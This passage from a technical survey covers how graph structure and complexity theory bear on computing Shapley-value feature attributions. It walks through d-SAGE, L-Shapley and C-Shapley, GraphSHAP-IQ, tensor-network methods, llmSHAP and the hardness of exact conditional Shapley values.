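Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show how a feature's position in a faithful graph affects its Shapley terms. They assume that any additional information about the target raises the value function, as it does under log loss. A feature's terms are then all positive if and only if an arrow joins it to the target. A feature connected to the target only through other variables has at least one zero term, and a feature with no path to the target has only zero terms.

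A feature can have the highest Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known. In an example from Ma and Tourani, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent features with variance 4. The target is their sum plus noise of variance 4, and a fourth feature, $S$, is their sum plus independent noise of variance 4. $S$ adds nothing once $A$, $B$ and $C$ are known, but it is the best single predictor, and its Shapley value is 0.255 of the target's variance, against 0.165 for each of the others. Only one of the 32 terms in this example is zero, so a graph would save little computation.

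Ma and Tourani also state that if conditioning on $X_j$ makes $X_i$ independent of the target, but conditioning on $X_i$ does not make $X_j$ independent of it, then $X_j$ has the larger Shapley value. This is true in the chain, but it can fail when there is a collider, because the proof assumes that $X_i$ and the target remain independent when further features are known. Suppose $X_i$ and $Y$ are unrelated and both have variance 1, $X_j$ has a correlation of 0.1 with $Y$, and a third feature, the collider, is the sum of $X_i$ and $Y$ plus a little noise. Knowing both $X_i$ and the third feature reveals $Y$ almost exactly, so $X_i$ has a Shapley value of about 0.25, and $X_j$ has a value of about 0.005.

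### d-SAGE

Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, turned the idea into an algorithm for conditional SAGE values, called d-SAGE:

1. Learn a directed graph of all the features and the target from the data.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Add the features one at a time. Before each addition, check whether the features already added d-separate the new one from the target. If they do, record a surplus contribution of zero. Otherwise, estimate the contribution with conditional draws.
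4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new orders and average the results.

The algorithm learns the graph only once, and each d-separation check takes time linear in the size of the graph. Estimating a contribution takes much longer.

Luther and colleagues compared two methods for learning the graph. Hill climbing changes one arrow at a time as long as the change improves a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra arrows. Tabu search extends hill climbing so that it can move past a graph that no single change improves. Tabu search took about twice as long but did at least as well, so they used it for d-SAGE.

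d-SAGE was tested on twelve simulated graphs with 10 to 100 variables, all with linear relationships and normal noise. The table shows the share of surplus contributions that d-separation makes zero, for a randomly chosen target.

| Variables | 2 connections per variable | 3 connections | 4 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 76.5% | 62.3% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 55.6% | 27.4% |
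| 100 | 63.2% | 55.2% | 15.1% |

The estimated running time fell by about these shares. The 96.1% share comes from a graph in which only one variable connects directly to the target, so the others add no information about the target once that variable is known. Learning a graph took between 0.06 and 39.9 seconds, which is negligible next to the time needed to compute the SAGE values.

Luther and colleagues ran SAGE and d-SAGE with the same feature orders, so that the scores could differ only because of the skipped terms. In the sparsest graphs with linear models, most of the larger scores differed by less than 1%. The largest difference was 2.7%, for a feature with a score of only about 0.007. With random forests, which predicted slightly worse than the linear models, the differences were somewhat larger.

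Luther and colleagues also applied d-SAGE to survey data on drug use, using a logistic regression to predict nicotine consumption for 1,885 people from twelve features. Learning the graph took 0.035 seconds, and five runs of ordinary SAGE took 12 hours and 14 minutes. The graph implied that about 38% of the terms were zero, and skipping them would save an estimated four and a half hours or more. They did not time a separate d-SAGE run, but replaced those terms with zeros in the SAGE output. Most scores hardly changed, but the score for education fell by about a third.

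#### Errors in the graph and in the model

If the learned graph misses a conditional independence, d-SAGE estimates a term it could have skipped, which takes extra time but does not change the result. If the graph contains a false independence, d-SAGE replaces a real contribution with zero and the score is too low. In the simulations, false independences were very rare, while missed ones were more common. 10,000 rows were enough to learn the sparsest graphs accurately, but the densest graphs with 50 or 100 variables needed at least 100,000.

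Luther and colleagues cite a proof that, with unlimited data, hill climbing does not produce false independences. The proof assumes faithfulness, which the example of two matching coins violates. Adding an arrow to the target from either coin alone does not improve the fit, so hill climbing from an empty graph would stop without adding either arrow. d-SAGE would then give both coins a score of zero.

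The skipped terms are also guaranteed to be zero only for the best possible predictor. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, suppose the trained model is $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$. When $X_1$ is known, learning $X_2$ raises this model's squared error by 0.0475, because the model wrongly relies on $X_2$. d-SAGE sets this term to zero because $X_2$ is independent of the target given $X_1$ in the graph. It therefore gives $X_2$ a score of 0.404 instead of 0.380, and the scores no longer add up to the model's total reduction in error. Skipping these terms can hide such faults from an analyst who is looking for them.

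The drop in education's score could come from either source, because nobody knows the true graph of the drug data or how close the logistic regression is to the best predictor. Luther and colleagues recommend estimating some of the skipped terms as a check.

### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

The earlier paper *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) fixes in advance which coalitions to examine. It treats features with a natural layout, such as the words in a sentence or the pixels in an image, as nodes in a graph, with lines joining neighbours. It assumes that distant features have little effect on one another's contributions.

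**L-Shapley**, or local Shapley, uses only the features within $k$ steps of $X_j$. If $N$ is this neighbourhood, including $X_j$ itself, the score is

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \binom{|N|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the ordinary Shapley value of $X_j$ in a game whose only players are the members of $N$. In a sentence, each word has $2k$ neighbours, so scoring all $d$ words takes $2^{2k}d$ evaluations of the model. With $k = 2$ and 100 words, that is 1,600, whereas the full Shapley value needs $2^{100}$. In an image, each pixel has four direct neighbours, so even $k = 1$ takes 16 evaluations per pixel, or about 16,000 for a 32 by 32 image.

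**C-Shapley**, or connected Shapley, also drops any coalition with gaps. Chen and colleagues use a film review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". To score "not", L-Shapley may evaluate "It not heartwarming", a phrase that hardly occurs in real text, while C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs such as "not heartwarming". With $\mathcal{C}$ for the connected subsets of the neighbourhood that contain $X_j$, the score is

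$$\tilde\phi_j = \sum_{U \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\,\big[v(U) - v(U\setminus\{j\})\big].$$

In a sentence, this takes on the order of $k^2d$ evaluations.

The weights come from the random orders in which words join the coalition in the Shapley value. If a run $U$ containing $X_j$ has one word on each side, the fraction in the formula is the probability that, when $X_j$ joins, the other $|U|-1$ members of $U$ have already joined and the two bordering words have not. The part of the coalition connected to $X_j$ is then exactly $U$.

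#### Error bounds

Chen and colleagues measure dependence with a stricter version of conditional mutual information, which averages the absolute value of the log ratio:

$$I_a(X;Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}\left|\log\frac{p(X,Y \mid Z)}{p(X \mid Z)\,p(Y \mid Z)}\right|.$$

Their bounds require the neighbourhood of $X_j$ to contain a set $S$, which includes $X_j$, such that $X_j$ has at most $\varepsilon$ of this information about any features outside $S$. This must hold given any subset of the other members of $S$, whether or not the target is also given. The expected error is then at most $4\varepsilon$ for L-Shapley and $6\varepsilon$ for C-Shapley.

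The proof compares the surplus contribution of $X_j$ to a coalition with its contribution to the part of that coalition inside $S$. The difference consists of two log ratios, one with the target known and one without it, and each averages at most $\varepsilon$. The true Shapley value is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of a Shapley value calculated on $S$ alone. L-Shapley is also within $2\varepsilon$ of that value, so it is within $4\varepsilon$ of the true one. C-Shapley also leaves out the coalitions with gaps, which adds another $2\varepsilon$ to the bound.

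The condition is stronger than it looks, because "any subset" includes the empty one. $X_j$ must therefore be nearly independent of distant features even when nothing else is known. The chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ fails this test, since $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated until $X_2$ is known. The table applies the formulas to the chain, with the reduction in squared error as the value function:

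| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 3 |
| L-Shapley, $k = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| C-Shapley, $k = 2$ | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 2.20 |
| Myerson value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3 |

L-Shapley gives $X_1$ too much credit because the neighbourhood of $X_1$ leaves out $X_3$, which would have made it redundant.

Another reason the C-Shapley scores are too low is that the published weights add up to less than 1. They assume that every run has a bordering word on each side, which is false at the ends of a sentence, and they leave out runs that extend beyond the neighbourhood. For a word in the middle of a long sentence, they add up to only 0.53 with $k = 1$ and 0.64 with $k = 2$. If such a word is unrelated to the rest of the sentence and adds the same amount to every coalition, its $\varepsilon$ is zero, but with $k = 2$ C-Shapley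 gives only 64% of its true score. The $6\varepsilon$ bound therefore does not hold for the formula as published. This affects rankings less than scores, because the shrinkage is the same for all words away from the ends.

#### The Myerson value

The Myerson value comes from a 1977 paper on cooperation between players who can work together only if a graph connects them. It is the Shapley value of a modified game, in which a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of the values of its connected pieces. In the chain, $X_1$ and $X_3$ are not neighbours, so together they count as $1 + 3 = 4$, although knowing both is worth only 3. This lowers the score of $X_2$, which now seems to reduce the coalition's value when it joins them.

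Chen and colleagues show that C-Shapley with an unlimited neighbourhood equals the Myerson value if the contributions of disconnected groups of features add up. The equality again requires the correct weights at the ends. Additivity is plausible for two unrelated phrases in a review, but it fails for redundant features like $X_1$ and $X_3$ and for features that interact at a distance.

#### Tests on text and images

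Chen and colleagues compared their methods with KernelSHAP and other methods, allowing each four model evaluations per feature. They masked the words each method ranked highest and measured how far the log odds of the predicted class fell. On film reviews, L-Shapley did best. On news articles, L-Shapley and C-Shapley both beat the other methods. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley won by a large margin, while L-Shapley, which could use only the two adjacent words, did poorly. On small images of digits and animals, C-Shapley did best, and L-Shapley would have needed too many evaluations.

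All the methods in these tests replaced missing words with a fixed padding symbol and missing pixels with the average brightness. The error bounds do not apply to these scores, because the bounds concern the true conditional distribution of the target given the known features. When the replacement is fixed, the dependence between words does not affect the calculation. Whether an analyst can ignore distant words then depends only on whether the model combines them with nearby ones.

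### Communities of brain regions

Li, Dvornek and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Interpretation of Deep Learning Models Using Graph Structure*, used a similar approach to find which brain regions a neural network relied on to recognise autism. They divided brain scans of 82 autistic children and 48 others into 116 regions, and joined two regions in the graph if the correlation between their activity was above average. Such a graph also joins regions that are correlated only through a third one, a kind of link that the graphical lasso is designed to remove.

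One of their methods, C-SVE, calculates a region's Shapley value among its direct neighbours, like L-Shapley with $k = 1$. The other, H-SVE, divides the graph into communities, which are groups of regions with many links inside the group and few to other groups, and calculates Shapley values within each community separately. The scans had ten communities. For large groups, both methods sample 1,000 random orders.

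Independence between communities does not guarantee that H-SVE gives the exact Shapley values, although Li and colleagues state that it does. The target can still combine features from different communities. If each of the two coins forms its own community, H-SVE gives both a score of zero, but their true Shapley values are half a bit each. The condition for C-SVE rules out this case because it also requires independence given the target.

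Li and colleagues corrupted the regions that each method ranked as important and measured how much the network's predicted probability of the correct class fell. It fell by 0.720 with C-SVE, 0.693 with H-SVE, and 0.335 with a method that scores one region at a time. The test included only seven autistic children, so the accuracy losses of 0.714 for both new methods and 0.428 for the single-region method mean five and three fewer children classified correctly. Explaining the seven predictions took almost six hours with C-SVE and more than seven hours with H-SVE. The paper's formulas are conditional, but its sampling algorithm uses marginal draws because it fills in missing regions with values from a random training scan.

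### Graph neural networks

Skipping Shapley terms can be exact when a model has a graph built into it. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each layer updates every node using information from its direct neighbours, so after two layers a node's state depends only on nodes at most two steps away.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, use this limit with the Möbius interaction, the part of a coalition's value that no smaller coalition within it supplies:

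$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

In the earlier house example, area was worth 60, rooms 50 and both together 70, so $m(\text{both}) = 70 - 60 - 50 = -40$. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its interactions, each divided equally among the features involved. For area, this gives $60 - 40/2 = 40$, as before.

If a group of nodes does not fit inside any single node's neighbourhood, no node's state depends on all of them, so their interaction is zero. The GraphSHAP-IQ method therefore evaluates only coalitions that fit inside one neighbourhood. For a one-layer network and 30 atoms in a row, there are 116 such coalitions. The number grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes, but exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. For a real molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 evaluations instead of about a billion.

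The table shows the approximate reduction in evaluations for three sets of molecules:

| Dataset | Average number of atoms | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | $10^4$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| COX2 | 41.2 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |

The result holds only if the network combines the final states of its nodes with a linear function. When Muschalik and colleagues used a small neural network for this step instead, interactions appeared between atoms far apart in the molecule.

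GraphSHAP-IQ also replaces missing atoms with a fixed value, the average over the molecule. Drawing their values conditional on the known atoms would undo the reduction in computation, because a distant known atom could then change the expected values of missing atoms inside a neighbourhood. The calculation would stay exact with conditional draws only if the features themselves were independent at that distance.

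#### Fitting a small model of the coalition values

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) evaluates a model on a small sample of coalitions and fits a tensor network, a compact formula that predicts the value of every other coalition. The tensor network has the same shape as the input graph, with a small table of numbers for each node and links between the tables of neighbouring nodes. The size of each link, called the bond dimension, limits how complicated the interactions across it can be. If the two halves of a graph contribute separately to the prediction, a bond dimension of 2 between them is enough.

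The method then calculates the Shapley values of the fitted formula exactly, without sampling. Suppose that every feature joins a coalition independently with its own probability, $z_j$, and let $\tilde v(z)$ be the average value of the resulting coalition. The Shapley value is the average effect of raising one feature's probability while all the probabilities move together from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial z_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

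In the house example, with $a$ and $r$ as the probabilities for area and rooms, $\tilde v = 60a + 50r - 40ar$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $60 - 40r$, and its average for $r$ between 0 and 1 is 40. With $n$ features, the function to be averaged is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ points determine it.

On molecules small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the true Shapley values after as few as 50 evaluations. Two sampling methods, SHAP-IQ and GraphSVX, needed 10 to 100 times as many. Cosine similarity is 1 whenever two lists of scores are proportional, so it would not show whether every score was too small by the same factor, as with C-Shapley. If distant nodes interact strongly, the method needs larger bond dimensions and therefore more evaluations.

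### Images and language models

Analysts can also group features into a hierarchy. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) divides an image into regions, then repeatedly divides those into smaller ones, down to single pixels. It calculates Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that uses only orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. With 50 features in five groups of ten, a feature's coalitions can include any of the $2^9$ subsets of the other features in its group, but must include all or none of each of the other four groups. This gives $2^9 \times 2^4 = 8{,}192$ coalitions per feature, instead of $2^{49}$.

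For text, *SyntaxShap* (2024) evaluates only coalitions that fit the sentence's dependency tree, which represents the grammatical relations between words. Its scores no longer add up to the model's output. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) applies L-SHAP, a local method like L-Shapley, to summaries and answers to questions.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) slides a window of $w$ neighbouring features along the prompt, calculates Shapley values within each window, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. For $n$ features, this takes about $2^w(n-w+1)$ calls to the model. With ten features and a window of three, that is 64 calls, instead of 1,024 for exact Shapley values. Unlike L-Shapley, which leaves out everything beyond the neighbourhood, this method always keeps the features outside the window. With a window of one,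 it therefore measures what a feature adds when all the others are present. A phrase that the prompt repeats outside the window would get little or no credit.

Naudot and colleagues prove with an example that the window breaks two of the Shapley axioms. Four features, $a$ to $d$, have value only in three coalitions: $v(\{a,b\}) = v(\{b,c\}) = 1$ and $v(\{a,b,c,d\}) = 2$. Their calculation leaves out the features beyond the window, contrary to their own algorithm. If we keep those features in, a window of two gives these scores:

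| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Sliding window | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.25 |

The scores still do not add up to 2, and $a$ and $c$ still get different scores even though they contribute equally to every coalition.

They tested the method with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had to name the likely disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms. With a window of three, the method's agreement with full Shapley values was between that of removing one symptom at a time and that of a full calculation with stored answers in stability. Storing answers matters because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. If the algorithm queries the model again each time a coalition recurs, the random differences do not cancel, and the scores may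 not sum to the difference between the model's output with all the symptoms and with none.

*SPEX* (2025) searches the model's outputs for interactions instead of assuming that nearby words interact. It assumes that only a few of the possible interactions matter and finds them with a sparse Fourier transform, which recovers a signal with few components from a limited number of measurements. This raises the feasible number of inputs from about 20 to about 1,000. On three tasks with long texts, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

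SPEX needs tens of thousands of calls to the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) found that when a group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. Their method fits boosted trees to the model's outputs for partly masked texts and extracts the interactions from the trees. It used a tenth as many calls as SPEX and was 20% more faithful than scoring each input separately. Two words that matter only in combination, like the two coins, do not follow this pattern, so the method is more likely to miss them.

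## When exact conditional Shapley values can be computed efficiently

Even when a dependence graph shows that some Shapley terms are zero, a dense graph can leave most of the $2^d$ coalitions to evaluate. Complexity theorists look for algorithms that avoid this for a given class of models, such as decision trees, and a given class of feature distributions. They want the running time to grow polynomially with the number of features instead of doubling with each new one. Such algorithms sometimes exist. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which takes one multiplication however many coalitions there are.

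Two terms describe problems for which most computer scientists believe no polynomial algorithm exists:

- A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial algorithm for it would also solve every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.
- A problem is **#P-hard** if a polynomial algorithm for it would also count the solutions of every such problem.

The results below assume that each feature takes finitely many values and that the algorithm receives the exact distribution of the features. As Olsen and Christensen point out, the distribution is usually an estimate in practice, so an exact algorithm computes exact scores for a fitted distribution that may differ from the real one.

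### Independent features

If the features are independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that computing them is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. Conversely, they obtain the Shapley values by computing the average several times with altered feature probabilities.

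Take the model $f(x) = x_1x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and explain the input (1, 1). The empty coalition is worth ¼, each feature alone ½, and both together 1. Now raise each feature's probability of being 1 from ½ to $(\tfrac12+z)/(1+z)$ and multiply the average prediction by $(1+z)^2$:

$$(1+z)^2\left(\frac{\tfrac12+z}{1+z}\right)^2 = \tfrac14 + z + z^2.$$

The coefficients ¼, 1 and 1 are the total values of the coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2. With $d$ features, the averages at $d+1$ different values of $z$ determine all the coefficients. Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so these totals are enough. Running the calculation once with $X_j$ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0 gives the score of $X_j$.

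The average prediction is easy to compute for linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees. Computing it is #P-hard for logistic regressions that output probabilities and for neural networks with sigmoid units, even if every feature is a fair coin flip. The log odds of a logistic regression are linear in the features, so their Shapley values are easy to compute.

### Why simple dependence makes the problem hard

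In a naive Bayes distribution, one variable influences all the others, which are independent of one another given that variable, as with a disease and its symptoms. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that under such a distribution it is NP-hard to decide whether a conditional Shapley value exceeds a given threshold. This is true even for the model $f(x) = x_0$, which returns whether the patient has the disease. The marginal score of $X_0$ is $x_0$ minus its average. Each conditional expectation is also easy to compute, since Bayes' rule gives the probability of the disease for any set of symptoms. The difficulty comes from summing the terms over all coalitions.

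The proof uses the number partitioning problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-hard. Suppose the numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ add up to $2c$. The proof gives each number its own symptom and sets the probabilities so that, when the symptoms in $S$ are present, the log odds of the disease are

$$m\Big(\sum_{i\in S}k_i - c - \tfrac12\Big),$$

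where $m$ is a large constant. The disease is then almost certain if the numbers in $S$ add up to more than $c$, and almost impossible otherwise. Now pair each $S$ with the set of all the other symptoms, which has the same Shapley weight. If the two sums differ, one set makes the disease almost certain and the other makes it almost impossible. If the sums are equal, both make it almost impossible.

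For a patient with the disease and every symptom, the Shapley value of $X_0$ is 1 minus the weighted average of these probabilities. It is almost exactly ½ if no equal split exists and larger if one does. For example, the numbers 1, 1 and 4 give 0.5, while 1, 2 and 3, which can be split equally because 3 = 1 + 2, give 0.583. A fast algorithm for Shapley values would therefore solve number partitioning.

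The proof has a technical weakness in that it needs the probabilities to be stored as logarithms. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and the odds in the construction are exponentials of those numbers. The probabilities would therefore be too long to count as a short input if they were written as ordinary fractions.

Bayesian networks and Markov random fields can both represent naive Bayes, so the hardness result for naive Bayes extends to them. Fitting a Markov random field, as covered information disentanglement does, therefore doesn't by itself make conditional Shapley values easy to compute.

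Van den Broeck and colleagues also consider the distribution that gives equal probability to each row of a dataset. The value of a coalition is then the average prediction over the rows that match its known values, which takes one pass through the data. But computing the Shapley values is #P-hard, and the proof uses only tables of zeros and ones, so it does not rely on probabilities that take many digits to write. The tree algorithm in the SHAP library gave $375,000 instead of $472,000 in the earlier house example. Because of this hardness result, no correction can make it both exact and polynomial-time unless #P-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

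### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the features have an order and each depends directly only on the one before it. Hourly temperatures might roughly follow this pattern. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for conditional Shapley values that allows dependent features.

In a chain of three binary features, the first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later one keeps the previous value with probability 0.9. Suppose $x_1 = x_3 = 1$ and $x_2$ is missing. If $x_2 = 1$, the chain kept its value twice, which has probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If $x_2 = 0$, it changed twice, which has probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The missing value is therefore 1 with probability $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.988$. Features before $x_1$ or after $x_3$ would not change this result, so only the nearest known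 feature on each side matters.

Many coalitions therefore have the same value. In a chain of 41 features with a model that returns the middle one, about a trillion coalitions leave the middle feature out. The nearest known feature on each side can be in any of 20 positions or absent, so there are only $21 \times 21 = 441$ different cases.

More complicated models depend on several features, so the algorithm cannot list such cases and instead goes through the features in order, handling many coalitions together. The probability of the known values is a product with one factor for each known feature. In the example, the factors are 0.5 for $x_1 = 1$ and 0.82 for $x_3 = 1$ given $x_1 = 1$. To calculate the next factor, the algorithm needs only the current position, the position of the last known feature, and that feature's value. For 30 yes/no features, there are at most $31 \times 31 \times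 3 = 2{,}883$ combinations of these. The algorithm also tracks the number of known features, which determines the Shapley weight, and the model's own state.

The result covers three kinds of model:

- **Weighted automata** read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply a list of numbers by a matrix for each symbol. Some simple recurrent neural networks have this form.
- **Disjoint DNFs** are lists of yes/no rules of which at most one can apply to any input.
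- **Decision trees** with yes/no outputs can be rewritten as disjoint DNFs, with one rule for each path to a "yes" leaf.

The algorithm also extends to chains in which each feature depends on a small number of previous features. The proof assumes that every change from one value to another has positive probability, which rules out features that are exact copies of each other.

Chains and naive Bayes both have simple graphs without loops, but only the chain's structure helps with exact computation. In a chain, once a feature is known, anything beyond it adds no further information. In naive Bayes, every known symptom adds evidence about an unknown disease, so the value of a coalition depends on all its members.

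### Known cases

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to hidden Markov models, in which each observed feature depends on an unobserved state that can change from step to step. If the state never changes, such a model can reproduce any dataset, with the row number as the state, or naive Bayes, with the disease as the state.

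The table combines their results with the earlier ones, for local Shapley values of decision trees with yes/no outputs:

| Distribution of the features | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Markov chain | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Naive Bayes | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Rows of a dataset | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | Polynomial | #P-hard |

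Linear regressions and sums of trees follow the same pattern, because the scores for a sum of models can be found by adding each model's scores. The pattern does not extend to forests that classify by majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues turn a logical formula with $m$ conditions into such a forest by giving each condition its own tree and adding $m-1$ trees that always vote no, so the forest outputs yes only if every condition is true. They use this construction to show that the scores are NP-hard to compute even if every missing feature takes a fixed reference value. They also prove hardness results for several kinds of neural network.

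Their global scores are local Shapley values averaged over all inputs. The marginal version can be computed in polynomial time in the cases marked as polynomial in the table. The conditional version is uninformative because it is zero for every feature. This happens because the conditional value of any coalition, averaged over all inputs, equals the model's average prediction. SAGE avoids this by measuring the reduction in error, but Marzouk and colleagues leave its complexity to future work.

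### Tensor trains

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, extend the polynomial results for marginal Shapley values to a broader class of models and distributions. A tensor train represents a large table of numbers as a product of small matrices, one for each feature:

$$f(x) = G_1[x_1]\,G_2[x_2]\cdots G_d[x_d].$$

A tensor train computes each entry of a table as a product of matrices, one per feature, and the feature's value selects which matrix to use. For 30 yes/no features, the full table has about a billion entries, while a train of 10 by 10 matrices needs fewer than 6,000 numbers.

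If both the model and the distribution are tensor trains, the Shapley values can be written as a tensor train too, because the Shapley weights also have this form. Computing them then takes a chain of matrix multiplications, which a parallel computer can do in pairs, so 30 matrices take five rounds instead of 29 steps. With enough processors, the time grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of features. Decision trees, sums of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks can all be converted to tensor trains. Computing Shapley values for tensor networks of arbitrary shape is #P-hard.

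These results do not cover conditional Shapley values. They probably can't be extended to conditional values in polynomial time, because tensor trains can represent the rows of a dataset, and computing conditional values from those rows is #P-hard even for very simple models.

The same method applies to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Converting one to a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$ times a polynomial in the network's depth and input size. $W$ is the number of units in the widest layer, and $R$ is the largest number of active inputs that any unit needs in order to switch on. With $R = 5$, $R^W$ is 3,125 for a width of 5 and about 95 trillion for a width of 20. Depth matters much less, so a narrow network with many layers can be manageable when a wide one with a single hidden layer is not.

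### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Causal Shapley values, also called do-Shapley values, measure the effect of setting features instead of observing them. In the naive Bayes example, setting a symptom does not change the disease. Every coalition without $X_0$ therefore has the same value, which removes the computational difficulty.

Setting a feature has no effect on the target if every path of arrows from it to the target passes through another feature that is also set. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* uses this to sort coalitions into groups with equal values. The largest coalition in each group is called a closed set. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, the closed sets are the empty set, $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$.

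The algorithm finds the closed sets without listing all the coalitions:

1. Start with the set of all features, which is always closed.
2. Find the members that still have a path to the target free of other members. In the chain, this is only $X_3$.
3. Remove each of these in turn. Each removal gives another closed set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new closed set.

It then calculates one value for each group and multiplies it by the group's total Shapley weight, which has a simple formula. For $X_3$ in the chain, the result is

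$$\phi_3 = v(\{3\}) - \tfrac13v(\varnothing) - \tfrac16v(\{1\}) - \tfrac12v(\{2\}).$$

The squared-error values from the previous section fall into the same four groups, with values 3, 0, 1 and 2, and the formula again gives $11/6$.

The running time is proportional to $r(d+e+T)$, where $r$ is the number of closed sets, $e$ the number of arrows and $T$ the time to calculate one value. In a chain, $r$ is $d+1$, but if every feature has its own arrow to the target, all $2^d$ coalitions are closed and the method saves no computation. In causal graphs learned from 156 real datasets, $r$ was often far below $2^d$. These datasets had few enough relevant features to check every coalition, so the test does not show how $r$ grows in larger problems.

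If $r$ is too large, a variant of the algorithm evaluates as many groups as the user's computing budget allows, without repeating any, and estimates the scores from those. Its error fell to the level of rounding error once it evaluated $r$ groups, while ordinary sampling methods still had visible errors after $2r$ evaluations.

The paper also reduces the work of checking whether the causal effects can be calculated from the data, which hidden common causes can prevent. If the effect of setting each feature separately can be calculated, so can the effect of setting any combination, which means $d$ checks are enough instead of $r$.

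Asymmetric Shapley values, which add causes before their effects, also make the naive Bayes example easy. The disease is added first in every permitted order, so its score is $x_0$ minus the average. In other networks, computing even one conditional expectation can be hard. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) therefore focuses on restricted networks such as polytrees, in which at most one path connects any two variables and these computations take polynomial time.

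### What hardness means for approximate methods

These hardness results concern exact scores in the worst case and do not rule out estimates within a fixed margin of error. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, each surplus contribution lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging a feature's contributions over about 74,000 random orders puts its score within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability, however many features there are. Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes 100 times as many orders. The sampling bound in *Adalina* (2026) depends on the margin in the same way.

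The naive Bayes proof relies on differences far smaller than this. With 30 numbers and one equal split into groups of 15, the Shapley value exceeds ½ by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which is too small to matter in practice. Sampling orders avoids summing over every coalition, but the method still needs the value of each sampled coalition, or correct conditional draws to estimate it. Both are easy to get for naive Bayes, but exact conditional calculations are #P-hard for Bayesian networks in general.

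A guarantee on the relative error, such as a score within 10% of the true value, is much harder to achieve. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this for yes/no rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), even if it uses random sampling and the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

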